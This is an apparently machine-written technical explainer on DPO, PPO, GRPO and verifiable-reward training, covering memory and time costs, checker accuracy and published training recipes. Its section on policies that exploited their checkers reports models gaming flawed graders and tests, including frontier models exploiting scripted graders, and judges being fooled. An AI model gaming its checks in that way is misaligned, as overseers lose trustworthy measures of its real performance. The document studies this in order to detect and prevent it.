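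To test this measure, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to use ten words associated with authority more often. The weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. They used supervised fine-tuning, but the same calculation applies when comparing a DPO policy with its reference model.

Testing the implicit reward requires a trained policy, so it happens later than an audit of a reward model would. It can still be done before release, starting with an early checkpoint from a short run. Whichever method produced it, the finished policy needs its own tests for flattery, length, refusals and treatment of groups, because its outputs depend on the starting model and how far training moved it, as well as on the reward.

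## What does each method cost to run?

DPO on a fixed dataset uses the fewest computing resources, mainly because it generates no text during training. Generation takes about two thirds of the time in many reinforcement-learning runs and over nine tenths in some. Reinforcement learning also used to need much more memory than DPO, but GRPO, which has no value model, has closed most of that gap. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 288 GB with PPO, 160 GB with GRPO and 144 GB with DPO.

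### Memory for 8 billion parameters

PPO keeps four models on the GPUs, as Feng and colleagues point out: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Memory use depends on which models are being trained as well as how many there are, because a model in training takes far more memory than a frozen one. With Adam, the usual optimiser, and mixed-precision arithmetic, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. So a model with 8 billion parameters takes 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen.

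| Method | In training | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model, no KL penalty | Policy | Reward | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward, reference | 160 GB |
| PPO, all models the same size | Policy, value | Reward, reference | 288 GB |

Of the 144 GB difference in memory between PPO and DPO, the value model accounts for 128 GB and the reward model, which DPO is better known for removing, only 16 GB. PPO needs less memory if the reward and value models are smaller than the policy, as they were for the largest InstructGPT model.

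The first row is possible because the reference model never changes in standard DPO, so a program can compute its log-probabilities once and then unload it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation describes a setting for this in TRL, the company's open-source training library. For the 60,908 pairs that Ivison and colleagues used, the stored values would fill about half a megabyte. They don't depend on $\beta$ or the learning rate, so a team can reuse them for every run in a search over those settings. The shortcut doesn't work if the reference model changes during training.

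These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. Activations take more memory as batch size and response length grow. The totals also leave out the generation engine that reinforcement learning usually adds, a program such as vLLM that is built to produce text quickly. The engine holds its own 16 GB copy of the policy and a cache for every token of every unfinished response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 131 kB per token, so 64 responses of 16,000 tokens each would fill 134 GB, more than it takes to train the policy. To limit the memory needed, the engine and the training program can take turns on the same GPUs, an arrangement that OpenRLHF, another open-source library, calls its hybrid engine.

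The totals also exclude the earlier run that trains the reward model. That run needs 128 GB, but it finishes before reinforcement learning starts, so it adds to the total training time without raising peak memory.

Adapters cut all these figures. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the original model stays frozen. If the adapter has 80 million parameters, the policy takes 16 GB for the frozen weights and 1.3 GB for the adapter. Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, so DPO needs about 17 GB. GRPO with a full-size reward model needs about 33 GB, so either method fits on one 80 GB GPU.

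### Why generation takes so long

Generation accounts for only about a sixth of the arithmetic in GRPO with a reward model. Running a token through a model takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For each token, GRPO therefore needs about 12 operations per parameter: 2 to generate the token, 2 each to run the reward and reference models, and 6 to train the policy. DPO needs about 8, with 6 to train the policy and 2 to run the reference model.

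Generating responses takes most of the time because a language model writes one token after another. For each new token, the GPU has to read all 16 GB of the policy's weights from memory. At 3 terabytes per second that takes 5.3 milliseconds, so a response of 1,000 tokens takes at least 5.3 seconds, however fast the GPU calculates. When the response already exists, as it does in DPO, the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel. *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit, and puts a single round of generation for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 15 to 20 minutes.

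The reward model adds little time because it reads finished responses in a single pass. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls scoring time negligible.

Measurements of generation's share of training time vary widely. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found an average of 64% over the first 20 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found 65% to 72% in two setups. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the share was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and above 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. The length limit isn't the only factor, since *TAILROLL* (2026) also allowed 16,000 tokens and found a share of 62%, or 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step. At that rate, 100 steps take 3.6 days.

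Much of the generation time is spent waiting for a few long responses. Each time the GPU reads the weights, it can generate a token for every unfinished response, so generation is efficient while many are unfinished and becomes less efficient as they finish. In *EfficientRollout*'s measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, 99% of responses finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds, so about three quarters of the generation phase went to the last 1% of responses.

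Several of these papers propose ways to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a faster model guesses several tokens ahead and the policy checks the guesses in one pass. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast with no visible change in accuracy, but whole training steps became only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. Even instant generation would have made those steps at most 3.6 times as fast, because the other work would remain. *TAILROLL* cut its step time from 52 minutes to 41.

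None of these studies timed DPO on the same hardware, but the operation counts allow a rough estimate. Apart from generation, GRPO does about 10 operations per parameter for each token and DPO does 8. If generation takes two thirds of a GRPO step, GRPO should need nearly 4 times as long as DPO for each token of training text. If generation takes 91% of the step, GRPO should need about 14 times as long. This estimate assumes that the hardware runs the remaining work equally efficiently under both methods, and it doesn't account for the different amounts of text the two runs may train on.

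The estimate is probably too high for ordinary chat, because most of the measurements come from reasoning models, whose responses can run to thousands of tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the share also depends on the task, the model's size and the number of responses per prompt. OpenRLHF's developers put the share at 80% for RLHF in general, but they give no measurement.

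Online DPO has to generate responses too. With the same model, response lengths and number of samples, it should take about as long as GRPO. Training time therefore depends mainly on whether a team trains on fresh responses. The team can reduce some of the waiting by generating large batches less often, though Lanchantin and colleagues found this safer in maths than in chat.

### How GRPO and RLOO drop the value model

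Instead of using a value model to estimate the expected reward, GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. If the group's scores are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two responses in a group of eight score 1 and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two better responses get an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and the other six get $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. (PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by 7 instead of 8, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Training then raises the probability of the two better responses and lowers that of the other six.

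REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group from each response's score. In the same example, a response that scored 1 gets an advantage of $1 - 1/7 = +0.86$, and one that scored 0 gets $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$. Both advantages are 8/7 times the response's difference from the group mean, so for a fixed group size, RLOO's advantages are a constant multiple of GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation.

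That division matters more with a learned reward model than with right-or-wrong scores. Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 2.01 and the other six at 2.00. GRPO's advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, although a difference of 0.01 is probably noise. RLOO's advantages are +0.009 and −0.003, so the group hardly affects the policy. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, users can turn the division off or divide by the whole batch's standard deviation instead. Either option seems safer than the default for a team with a learned reward model.

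Subtracting the average score of a prompt's group of responses also suits reward models because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant, which the subtraction removes. OpenRLHF recently added FlashREINFORCE, which samples one response per prompt and subtracts the average of the whole batch. With a reward model, that would leave the arbitrary constants in the advantages.

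If all eight responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, but generating it still uses compute. This happens often when scores can only be 0 or 1 and the policy usually succeeds. Fewer than 1% of groups are tied at a 50% success rate, but about 66% are at 95%. OpenRLHF can filter out tied groups, but only after generating them. A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties.

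Dropping the value model, as GRPO does, also has drawbacks. A batch of 1,024 responses covers 1,024 prompts if PPO samples one response per prompt, but only 128 if GRPO samples eight. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas a value model can in principle help locate where the response went wrong.

### Tuning and monitoring

Labour is easier to overlook than memory and time, which show up in a budget. The table summarises what a team has to set and monitor.

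| | DPO | PPO | GRPO and RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | $\beta$, learning rate, passes over the data | $\beta$, two learning rates, batch size, clipping range | $\beta$, learning rate, group size, length limit |
| Useful logs | Probabilities of chosen and rejected responses | Reward, KL divergence, size of updates, value loss | Reward, spread within groups, truncated responses |
| Typical failure | Responses worsen while the loss falls | Updates are too large, or the policy exploits the reward model | Groups carry no signal, or the policy exploits the reward model |
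| When it shows | When someone samples from a checkpoint | Large updates at once, exploitation only in outside tests | Missing signal at once, exploitation only in outside tests |

DPO has the fewest settings, but its defaults in TRL can cause problems. TRL makes three passes over the data by default, and DPO can start to overoptimise during the first, so a team should save and test checkpoints well before training ends. By default, TRL also truncates each prompt and response to a combined 1,024 tokens. If two long responses first differ after that point, the truncated texts are identical and the model learns nothing from the pair.

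A widening gap between the implicit rewards in DPO's logs can also be mistaken for progress. Hugging Face notes that in practice the gap usually widens because the rejected responses become less likely, not because the chosen ones become more likely.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation recommends checking that the reward after the KL penalty keeps rising and that the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities stays near 1. A ratio of 2 or 0.1 means the updates are too large. These checks catch a broken run within a few steps, but a policy that exploits its reward model can pass both. A badly tuned run may also fail without looking broken, and Xu and colleagues' results show how much tuning can matter for PPO.

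TRL's default settings for GRPO set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty and the reference model and saves 16 GB of memory. Hugging Face justifies this with studies that found the penalty unnecessary, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, but those studies trained models on reasoning tasks with answers that a program could check. With a learned reward model, the penalty is still needed to keep the policy near responses that the model can score reliably. TRL also stops recording the KL divergence when $\beta = 0$, so the team can't see how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Turning the penalty back on raises the memory requirement from 144 GB to 160 GB.

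Fast generation engines can cause another failure that DPO on fixed pairs avoids. The engine and the training program hold the same weights but round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same response. An average difference of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which changes the response's probability by a factor of 2.7. Training then treats slightly off-policy responses as on-policy, which can make it unstable. TRL corrects for the mismatch by default, either by limiting the weight of the affected responses or discarding them.

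Mistakes also take less time to correct with DPO. Testing every combination of three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates takes nine runs. On the rough estimate above, nine DPO runs would take about as long as two or three GRPO runs over the same amount of text, or less than one if the responses are very long. DPO's failures may go unnoticed until someone reads the model's output, but the team usually has time to start again.

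### What the tools have changed since 2023

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, the usual alternative was PPO, which needed twice as much memory as DPO and a complicated training loop. The TRL library now makes GRPO almost as easy to start using as DPO. Its shortest DPO example specifies a model and a dataset, and its shortest GRPO example adds a reward function, which can be a learned reward model or a few lines of code.

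Running a training job well takes more work than starting one. OpenRLHF's example command for PPO sets about 40 options, many of which divide GPUs between the models and the generation engine. It also sets the value model's learning rate to 18 times the policy's. The library can train reward models and run DPO too, and changing one option switches from PPO to GRPO or RLOO. *OpenRLHF*, the developers' paper about the library, reports training 1.22 to 1.68 times as fast as competing frameworks.

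Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (March 2026) compares TRL with other tools. The ratings below are Hugging Face's own. They are partly a matter of judgement, and the company has an interest in the result.

| Tool | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning | Infrastructure burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Low |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | High |
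| verl | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Very high |
| Tinker | Low-level operations only | Low-level operations only | Low |

(OpenRLHF's documentation also lists IPO and cDPO.)

Verl is hard to run, but its users have trained models with 671 billion parameters. Tinker is a managed cloud service that runs the GPUs. By this account, it trains only adapters and has no ready-made DPO or reinforcement learning, so its users assemble the method themselves. Customers of a service like this don't have to work out memory requirements, but they still have to handle tuning and monitoring.

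Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation lists DPO, GRPO, RLOO and reward-model training as stable. PPO and online DPO are experimental, so their interfaces may change without notice. A team that wants to train on responses generated during training will therefore find GRPO better supported than online DPO.

The gap in memory and setup has therefore narrowed a great deal for models of this size, but the gap in running time hasn't, and it may have grown as reasoning models write longer responses. In Hugging Face's quick-start example, GRPO on a model with only half a billion parameters takes about a day on 8 GPUs, or about 192 GPU-hours. The script doesn't use vLLM, which would probably shorten the run. For models of about 70 billion parameters, the documentation suggests four machines with 8 GPUs each for training and a fifth just for generation.

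TRL's usual loop also runs generation and training in turn. Hugging Face plans a version that runs them at the same time, and OpenRLHF already has one. In this mode, the policy trains on slightly outdated responses, and OpenRLHF recommends it only once a team has confirmed that training still converges.

Monitoring has improved least. Hugging Face admits that training is "still too often driven by vibes" and plans to add automatic warnings for problems such as nearly identical scores within a group or too many updates outside the clipping range. It also hopes to detect when a policy is over-optimising its reward. That would be much more valuable, but the training logs alone may not contain enough information to do it.

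## When do verifiable rewards make preference data unnecessary?

A program that checks answers can replace both the reward model and the preference pairs used to train it, as long as the developer mainly wants correct answers. The clearest cases are mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with good tests. DeepSeek trained a model to solve competition mathematics this way without any preference labels, but the model was weak at ordinary chat. Most attempts to extend automatic checks to writing and advice reintroduce something very like a reward model.

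### Training on an automatic check

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking a response against something fixed, such as a known answer or a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on tuning a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective of reward-model RLHF, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with the checking program.

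*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, includes a competition problem in which the solver must find the only positive integer $n$ that makes a certain minimum a whole number. Solving it takes a page of algebra, and the answer is 12. To train on such a problem, the policy writes several solutions and puts each final answer in a box. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the boxed answer is 12 and 0 if it isn't, and ignores the algebra. Reinforcement learning then makes the solutions that ended in 12 more likely. A solution that reached 12 through two errors that cancelled out gets the same reward as a sound one.

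In a coding problem from the same paper, the policy must write code that takes a string and a number $k$ and counts the substrings in which each letter present appears exactly $k$ times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and $k = 2$ the answer is 3, and for "aaabbbccc" and $k = 3$ it is 6. The checker runs the policy's code on a set of inputs and gives a reward only if every output is right.

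These two examples would make a poor test on their own. Code that ignores the rule about neighbouring letters also prints 3 and 6, because neither string breaks the rule. Adding "aaazzz" with $k = 3$ catches the mistake, since the right answer is 2 and the faulty code prints 3.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need preference labels, but people still have to supply the answers and tests. For some competition problems whose tests weren't public, DeepSeek had an older language model write candidate tests. DeepSeek used known-correct programs to remove invalid tests, then kept those that caught known-incorrect programs. It left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement-learning data because their correctness is hard to determine.

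### Reasoning without preference labels

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the strongest evidence that verifiable rewards can be enough without preference data. DeepSeek started from a base model trained only to predict text, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and ran GRPO with one reward for a correct result and another for following the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

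Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses, far more than annotators could have compared. DeepSeek used no learned reward models in this run because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

Tülu 3 tests something narrower, because its verifiable-reward stage started from models already tuned on preferences with DPO. The stage used about 30,000 prompts: grade-school math problems from GSM8K, competition problems from the MATH dataset, and instructions with constraints that a program can check.

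| Benchmark | 8B, after DPO | 8B, after RLVR | 70B, after DPO | 70B, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains are small and mostly confined to the three skills that had a checker. When the researchers ran RLVR on GSM8K from a model without preference tuning, it reached the same training reward as the preference-tuned model but moved further from its starting point. Stronger starting models usually did better on the test problems. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's lowered GSM8K accuracy and made the overall results noisier. Preference data still helped indirectly, because PPO worked best when its value model started as a copy of a reward model.

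Later work has applied the method to other models and harder programming tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable problems strongly improved a base model's reasoning. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses it to train a model to fix real issues in software projects. Starting from a fine-tuned model, GRPO with a reward for correctness alone raised the share of 270 held-out issues fixed on the first try from 35.2% to 39.6%. With a reward that also gave credit for the model's own verification work, the share reached 43.0%, so rewarding correctness alone did not produce all the improvement possible.

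### When a check is enough

A check can replace preference labels when four conditions hold:

- Correctness is most of what the developer wants.
- The check is cheap and accurate.
- The model sometimes succeeds.
- The check keeps working after a policy has trained against it.

Accurate automatic checkers are hard to build. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. At least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were right, but the checkers recognised only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. They often rejected right answers because of notation, such as an answer of 0.5 where the key had 1/2. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs.

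A more accurate checker can improve the trained model. Some programming problems have many valid outputs, and a checker that compares the output with a single stored one will reject most of them. *ScaleBox* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 1,200 problems that needed custom checkers. Training with exact matching raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 25.1% to 27.2%, while training with the custom checkers raised it to 33.2%. The gain isn't always this large. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checker that was far better at classifying mathematics answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

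Cost can rule a check out too. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering in R1 because evaluating each attempt took so long.

GRPO needs the policy to succeed occasionally because it has nothing to reinforce when every response in a group scores 0. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains at least one success with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. The developer would have to generate about 100 responses, on average, to get one useful group. At a 10% success rate, 57% of groups contain a success.

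Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems, drawing more samples or first fine-tuning on worked solutions. Preference labels don't have this limitation, because an annotator can still say which of two failed attempts came closer.

### An imperfect checker

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right a fraction $p$ of the time, its mean reward is

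$$0.90\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85\,p$$

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, raising true success from 20% to 60% raises the mean reward from 0.22 to 0.56. The reward still goes up whenever the policy improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. Subtracting the group's mean, as GRPO does, removes the constant 0.05 and leaves the difference of 0.85 between the average rewards of right and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi give the general rule that random errors scale the signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, here $1 - 0.05 - 0.10$.

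A policy can therefore learn from a fairly bad checker if the errors are random. In one study from the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a signal of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

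Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. If one kind of wrong answer always passed the checker above, it would earn a reward of 1. At 20% true success, the mean reward is 0.22, so this wrong answer would score 0.78 above the mean, while a right answer, which earns 0.90 on average, would score 0.68 above it. Training would therefore reinforce the wrong answer more strongly than a right one each time the policy sampled it. A policy that gave only this kind of wrong answer would have a mean reward of 1.00, compared with 0.90 for a policy that was always right.

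The developer can't tell from the mean reward which of these is happening. The mean would also rise from 0.22 to 0.56 if true success stayed at 20% while the share of wrong answers that pass went from 5% to 47.5%. The developer needs a second measure, such as tests that are never used to compute the reward.

### Policies that exploited their checkers

Gupta and Joshi collect several cases in which researchers measured both the reward and the true performance.

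| Training setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with a flaw planted in the checker | Accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker |
| Logic puzzles, with a fixed rule-based checker | Reward kept rising after about step 250 while true performance stalled |
| Coding, with an evaluator the policy could interfere with | 99.9% of responses exploited the evaluator and 1.2% solved the problem |
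| Coding, with tests the policy could interfere with, eight models | Two models learned to exploit the tests, and their true performance stalled |
| Simple Python problems, with loose tests | Training reward 8.4 points higher, held-out accuracy almost unchanged |

The loose tests in the last case were comparatively harmless. They accepted wrong programs, but undeserved reward didn't grow over 800 training steps, so the policy had apparently not learned to exploit them. In the arithmetic study, the policy also didn't exploit a planted flaw that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. Their conclusion fits these cases well, but it implies that an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to what will happen during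 training.

Some frontier models also exploit graders, as small research models do. In an evaluation of 13 frontier models working with software tools, the share of attempts that exploited a scripted grader ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Better protection for the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how often the models completed their tasks. This is encouraging, but a policy in training has many more chances to find the remaining weaknesses than a model in an evaluation.

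### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that the content of the reward sometimes hardly mattered. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Taken at face value, only 7.7 points of the gain came from checking answers. But with random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

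*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same split between Qwen and Llama and attributed it to contamination, meaning the test problems had probably been in Qwen's training data. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the Qwen base model's starting score was probably too low because the test used a prompt format that didn't suit it. Some of the apparent improvement may have been the model adapting to the format.

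*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the memory explanation and hypothesises that training on such rewards pushes the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) focuses on the training algorithm instead, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's responses are. It also notes that its training problems come from datasets missing from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That is a reasonable argument that the model had not memorised the training problems, but the evidence of memorisation concerns the test problems.

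Memory of particular problems can't be the full explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave models random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens, even though there was no problem to remember. The paper's explanation is that random updates can sometimes strengthen a useful way of answering that the model already has. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

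*Olmo 3* uses random rewards to test whether benchmark problems remained in its base model's training data. The model gained nothing from them, which the paper takes as evidence that the problems had been removed. The result is consistent with that, but OLMo 2 had also gained little in the earlier experiments, so this family of models may simply respond less.

These results make a higher score on an old benchmark weak evidence that the model learned anything from a checker, especially for Qwen, but they don't show that checkers are useless. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The high tolerance for reversed rewards was also a Qwen result on MATH-500, so it deserves some suspicion. Adding a control run with random rewards, testing a second model family and using a benchmark newer than the model would settle most of these doubts.

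### What checks miss

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only for correctness, mixed English and Chinese in the same response, and its reasoning was hard to read. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 87.6 for DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, whose training also used example responses and reward models. The last stage of that training combined verifiable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6, but AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage also used new prompts, so the reward models may not account for all of the improvement.

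The extra training reduced accuracy on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1 solved 78.8% of the problems and R1-Zero solved 88.1%. A developer who wants only answers might reasonably prefer R1-Zero, even though it is less polished.

Some aspects of style are easy to check. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the target language, which made its reasoning more readable but slightly reduced its performance. A program can also count words or confirm that a response has three bullet points.

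Verifiable rewards don't cover tone and judgement. Suppose a user writes that they have suddenly stopped taking a prescribed drug and asks how long it stays in the body. A checker can confirm the number of hours, but not whether the response should have urged the user to call a doctor, or whether it did so in a way that would make them more likely to call. Harm is similarly hard to check, because the same instructions can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. Fiction has no reference answer to check against.

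### Rubrics, judges and reference answers

A rubric breaks a vague goal into criteria that are easier to mark. For the question about the drug, a rubric might give 3 points for advising the user to call a doctor, 2 for giving the correct duration, and 1 for avoiding jargon. A language model marks the response on each criterion. A response that meets only the first and third earns 4 points out of 6, or a reward of 0.67.

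This makes the reward easier to inspect, but errors can come from the judge or the rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical rubrics in which the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges who compared whole responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy criteria that left out much of what makes a response good.

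A developer can also ask a judge model for an overall score or verdict. In one study from the survey, policies exploited ordinary judges of every size. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before deciding did better under the judge used for evaluation, but only because their responses fooled that judge as well. Benchmark accuracy is again a poor guide. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but it trained better policies.

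The third approach needs a reference answer but no judge. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this approach on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models.

For long answers, the choice between probability and log-probability determines whether the policy gets a useful signal. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Raising each token's probability to 0.6 multiplies that by tens of millions, but the result is still too close to zero to learn from. The same change raises the log-probability from −69 to −51, which is easy to learn from.

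On mathematics problems with short answers, log-probability rewards worked as well as an ordinary checker or slightly better. On long answers they only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the policy's reasoning became very short. The method is then close to imitating the reference answers, which needs no reinforcement learning. Log-probability rewards can also score a good answer too low when its wording differs from the reference, much as DPO's implicit reward does.

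| Source of the score | What people supply | Is it a reward model again? |
|---|---|---|
| A program that matches answers or runs tests | Answers or tests | No |
| A language model that compares a final answer with a reference | Reference answers | Partly, because the question is narrow but the policy can still fool the model |
| A language model that marks a rubric | Criteria | Yes, for any criterion that takes judgement |
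| A language model that scores open-ended quality | Instructions, and sometimes labels | Yes |
| The policy's own probability for a reference answer | Reference answers | No, but on long answers it is close to imitation |

A prompted judge is not strictly a reward model, because nobody has fitted it to preference pairs for this purpose. In practice the difference is small, because a policy can exploit a judge's errors too. Training against a judge therefore requires the same audits, KL penalty and fresh human checks as training against a reward model. The judge's developers have probably tuned it on preferences, in which case the project still depends on preference data that somebody else collected.

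*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses a checker that gives 1 or −1 wherever an answer is verifiable. For open-ended tasks, it trains a reward model, built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, to give scores from −5 to 5. This division seems sensible because it limits the reward model to tasks where nothing better is available.

### Preference pairs from a checker

A checker can also supply data for DPO if the training program pairs a response that passed with one that failed. Online DPO on such pairs matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, so a team that already runs DPO can use verifiable rewards without switching methods. The team can also mix these pairs with human-labelled ones.

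The labels are cleaner than human preferences in one respect. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the policy is right 20% of the time, and the two responses in each pair are independent attempts at the same problem. The pairs then divide as follows:

| Pair | 20% true success | 1% true success |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response right, rejected response wrong | 80% | 15% |
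| Both wrong | 18% | 85% |
| Both right | 2% | Almost none |
| Chosen response wrong, rejected response right | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Hardly any checker-labeled pairs favor the worse response, whereas annotator agreement suggests that 16% or more of human labels are flipped. But on hard problems, most pairs compare two wrong answers that differ only in whether they passed the checker. DPO on those pairs trains the policy to produce whatever makes a wrong answer pass. The simplest precaution is to leave out problems the policy almost never solves, or to run a stricter check on the few responses that passed.

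## Which methods do published training recipes combine?

Most recipes published in 2025 and 2026 rely on verifiable rewards and add a reward model or a judge for whatever a program can't check. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) is the main developer that still uses a separate DPO stage. In the clearest published test of removing that stage, also from AI2, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 2.2 points.

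### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's reports show that it switched from PPO to DPO between Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). For Llama 2, Meta trained two reward models on human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used them to pick the best of several samples for further fine-tuning, then ran PPO against them. For Llama 3, it still used a reward model to select samples, but followed this with DPO and repeated the cycle over several rounds. Meta said it chose DPO because the method needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions, but gave no figures for the comparison.

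### Recipes since Tülu 3

Since Tülu 3 in late 2024, AI2 has followed supervised fine-tuning and DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek instead alternated supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in R1 to fix R1-Zero's readability problems. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a larger model in the same family, also puts RLHF last. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one large reinforcement-learning run followed by distillation, in which a model learns from other models' outputs or probabilities.

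| Recipe | Direct preference stage | Reward or judge model | Verifiable rewards | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | DPO, second of three stages | A language model labels the pairs | Last stage | DPO brings the model closer to human preferences |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | Reward models for helpfulness and safety, in the last stage | Both reinforcement-learning stages | Alternating stages fixes unreadable, mixed-language output |
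| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, second of three stages | A prompted judge scores chat in the last stage | Last stage | DPO still helps after imitation has stopped helping |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | DPO, second of three stages | A GPT judge labels some pairs, and a prompted judge scores chat in the last stage | Last stage | DPO improves everyday use and keeps answers short |
| Nemotron 3 Super | None listed | RLHF, after the verifiable stages | First two reinforcement-learning stages | RLHF improves instruction following, robustness and interaction |
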